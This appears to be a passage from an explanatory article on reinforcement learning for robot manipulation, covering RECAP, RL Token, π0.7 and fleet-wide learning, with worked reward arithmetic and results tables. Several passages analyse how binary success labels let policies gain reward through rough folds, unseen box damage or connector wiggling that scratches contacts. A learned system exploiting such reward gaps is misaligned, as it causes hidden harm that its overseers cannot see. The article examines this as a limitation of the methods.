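The reward formula has no term for force or damage, which affect the reward only if they lead a person to label the attempt as a failure. Raters judged each task on several criteria, which the researchers combined into one label. For laundry, the criteria included the quality of the fold and where the robot put the folded item. For boxes, they included damage and whether the stack was stable. An espresso attempt failed if the robot dropped the portafilter or spilled the coffee.

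A visibly crushed box can therefore count as a failure. But if the robot squeezes a box too hard without leaving a mark, or slowly wears out its gripper, the attempt still looks like a success. The people who judged clips of Hopper had the same difficulty with motor torque.

The label also has no grades between success and failure. Once a fold is good enough to pass, only finishing sooner can increase the reward. Suppose a careful fold takes 100 seconds, or 5,000 steps, and a rough one takes 80 seconds, or 4,000 steps. If a failure subtracts 10,000 from the reward and raters reject rough folds 5 percentage points more often (both figures are invented), the rough method loses an extra 500 on average from failures but gains 1,000 by finishing sooner. It earns more reward overall until raters reject it 10 points more often. If the only harm is wear that nobody notices, increasing the penalty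 for failure would not change which method earns more.

Like BFM-Zero's policy, RECAP's is unlikely to discover a bizarre loophole, because it learns by copying recorded actions. But a rough movement that occasionally occurs in practice can become more common if it saves time, as the straight grip did in the earlier example.

Amin and colleagues list several other limits. People still have to label attempts, correct the robot and reset the scene. The robot learns in separate rounds instead of continuously, and it finds new solutions only through randomness in its policy or human help. The researchers did not systematically test choices such as the advantage threshold.

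### Plugging in a cable faster than the demonstrators

With T-shirts and shorts, practice brought the robot close to the speed of the expert who had collected the data. It became so fast that operators found it hard to make useful corrections. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of a robot surpassing its demonstrators. It left most of a VLA's work unchanged and used reinforcement learning only for the most delicate part of each task. The tasks were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger and plugging in an Ethernet cable.

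A VLA has billions of parameters, too many to retrain after every attempt. Its internal description of a scene is also too large for a small network to learn from quickly, so Xu and colleagues trained a network to compress this description into a short list of numbers, which they call the RL token. A second network had to reconstruct the original description from the token, so the token would keep the important information. This step needed no labels or rewards.

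They then froze the VLA and trained two small networks. The critic predicts the return, like the Q-function in QT-Opt. The actor receives a chunk of ten actions from the VLA, covering a fifth of a second, and revises it. The actor's training minimises

−Q(s, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where ã is the VLA's proposal, a is the revised version and β controls how costly it is to depart from the proposal. Suppose the critic's prediction rises by 0.4 for every millimetre that the gripper pushes beyond the proposal, and β is 0.1. For a push of x extra millimetres, the loss is −0.4x + 0.1x², which is lowest at x = 2. Doubling β would reduce the extra push to 1 mm.

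The program replaced the proposal with zeros in half of the training examples so that the actor wouldn't just copy it. The only reward was a 1, given when a person marked the attempt as a success. Taking longer had no separate penalty, but discounting made an earlier success worth more.

Learning to insert the Ethernet cable took two hours, of which the robot spent only 15 minutes on the insertions themselves. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the median lengths of the insertions, which at 50 steps per second correspond to these times:

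| Who controlled the robot | Median steps | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| The VLA alone | 228 | 4.6 seconds |
| People steering it | 146 | 2.9 seconds |
| The VLA with the trained actor | 66 | 1.3 seconds |

Half of the final attempts were faster than every demonstration. The VLA alone often approached the port, backed away and tried again. After training, the robot usually inserted the connector in one fluid movement. If it missed, it pressed and wiggled the connector until it went in. None of the demonstrations included this wiggling.

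Imitating human corrections, a form of DAgger, reached a similar success rate on the cable but improved speed much less. But the people in this comparison were steering the robot remotely and would probably be quicker with their own hands. The reward also didn't depend on the force on the port, so wiggling earned the same reward even if it scratched the contacts.

The researchers also tried HIL-SERL, the system that had learned to insert memory cards, but it failed on the Ethernet cable. They attribute the failure to the robot needing 50 commands per second, instead of the 10 in HIL-SERL's original setup, and no longer having a boundary to limit its movements. At 50 commands per second, a five-second insertion requires 250 decisions before the reward arrives, compared with 25 if the robot chooses ten actions at a time.

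Other tasks remained difficult. Success at inserting the screw rose from 20% to 65%, so the robot still failed in 35% of attempts. During training, people had to label attempts, make corrections and decide when the small actor should take over from the VLA.

By October 2026 other researchers were using the RL token as a baseline. *eRLT* (2026) replaces it with a token built from several layers of the VLA, which is meant to keep the information that matters for choosing actions. Its real-robot tasks are inserting a USB connector and inserting a motherboard's ribbon cable.

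### Learning from poor demonstrations

RECAP labels each action only as positive or negative. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) used more detailed labels to train a single general model by imitation. The data included poor demonstrations, failures and π*0.6's practice attempts. People scored the quality of recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the segments where the robot made a mistake. A program added the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps.

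All of this became part of the model's input, together with the instruction, so a sloppy fold with a score of 2 teaches the model to fold at quality 2. When the robot is running, the engineers request quality 5, no mistakes and a length near the fastest 15% of recordings for that task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) explains that without these labels, poor recordings could teach the model worse actions.

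Ai and colleagues tested this with human demonstrations of laundry folding. They ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, then made four training sets from the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. On each set they trained one model with the marks and one without, eight in total. Adding poorer demonstrations could make the robot worse without the marks, but with them performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the data fell.

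The general model, π0.7, matched the specialised policies from the RECAP experiments on all their tasks and had higher throughput for varied laundry and boxes. It did worse when the researchers removed either the marks or the attempts that robots had made on their own. So although π0.7 learned by imitation, it benefited from examples from reward-driven training.

With the marks, an operator can also change the balance between speed and quality after training, by requesting a longer attempt. RECAP's reward fixes that balance in advance, through the size of the failure penalty. But a person's quality score, like a success label, leaves out whatever the person couldn't see, so requesting a score of 5 does not rule out hidden damage.

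The model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, but only 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of a task and a robot. In one such test, it folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that had never been used for laundry in its training data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, about the same as the 80.6% achieved by ten experienced operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time.

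### Sharing practice across a fleet

One robot collects experience slowly, but several can contribute to the same policy. In April 2026 the robot maker AgiBot described a system that trains while its robots work (*Learning while Deploying*, 2026). The policy first learns from stored demonstrations and earlier attempts. Robots then perform their tasks and upload the recordings, including failures and human corrections, to a central computer. The computer trains the policy on both old and new recordings and regularly sends an improved version back to all the robots.

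Like QT-Opt, the system learns a value function whose predictions depend partly on those it makes for later steps. To reduce the risk of overestimates, it learns the range of values for actions that occur in the data, then uses a chosen point in that range as its target. To improve the flow-matching policy, it calculates which small changes to an action would raise the predicted return and trains the policy to make them.

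The fleet's 16 two-armed robots performed eight tasks, including restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea. The accompanying paper, *Learning While Deploying* (2026), reports an average success rate of 95% for one policy that handled all eight, though AgiBot's researchers were evaluating their own system. At that rate, a robot that worked continuously on five-minute tasks would fail about once every 100 minutes. The largest gains were on tasks that took three to five minutes, where an early mistake can ruin a much later step.

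*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends this approach to as many as 96 robots, without further expert examples of correct actions. Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also gathered more data. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of adding robots, but it can't separate the effect of having more robots from that of having more recordings.

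Larger fleets also make it harder for people to label every attempt. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes earlier work by Ghasemipour and co-authors, who computed both the reward and the success label from predictions of the number of remaining steps, so that a fleet could practise with limited human supervision. But automatic labels can be consistently wrong, as Robometer's scores were when the arm opened the wrong drawer. If the robots shared a policy, they would all learn the same mistake.
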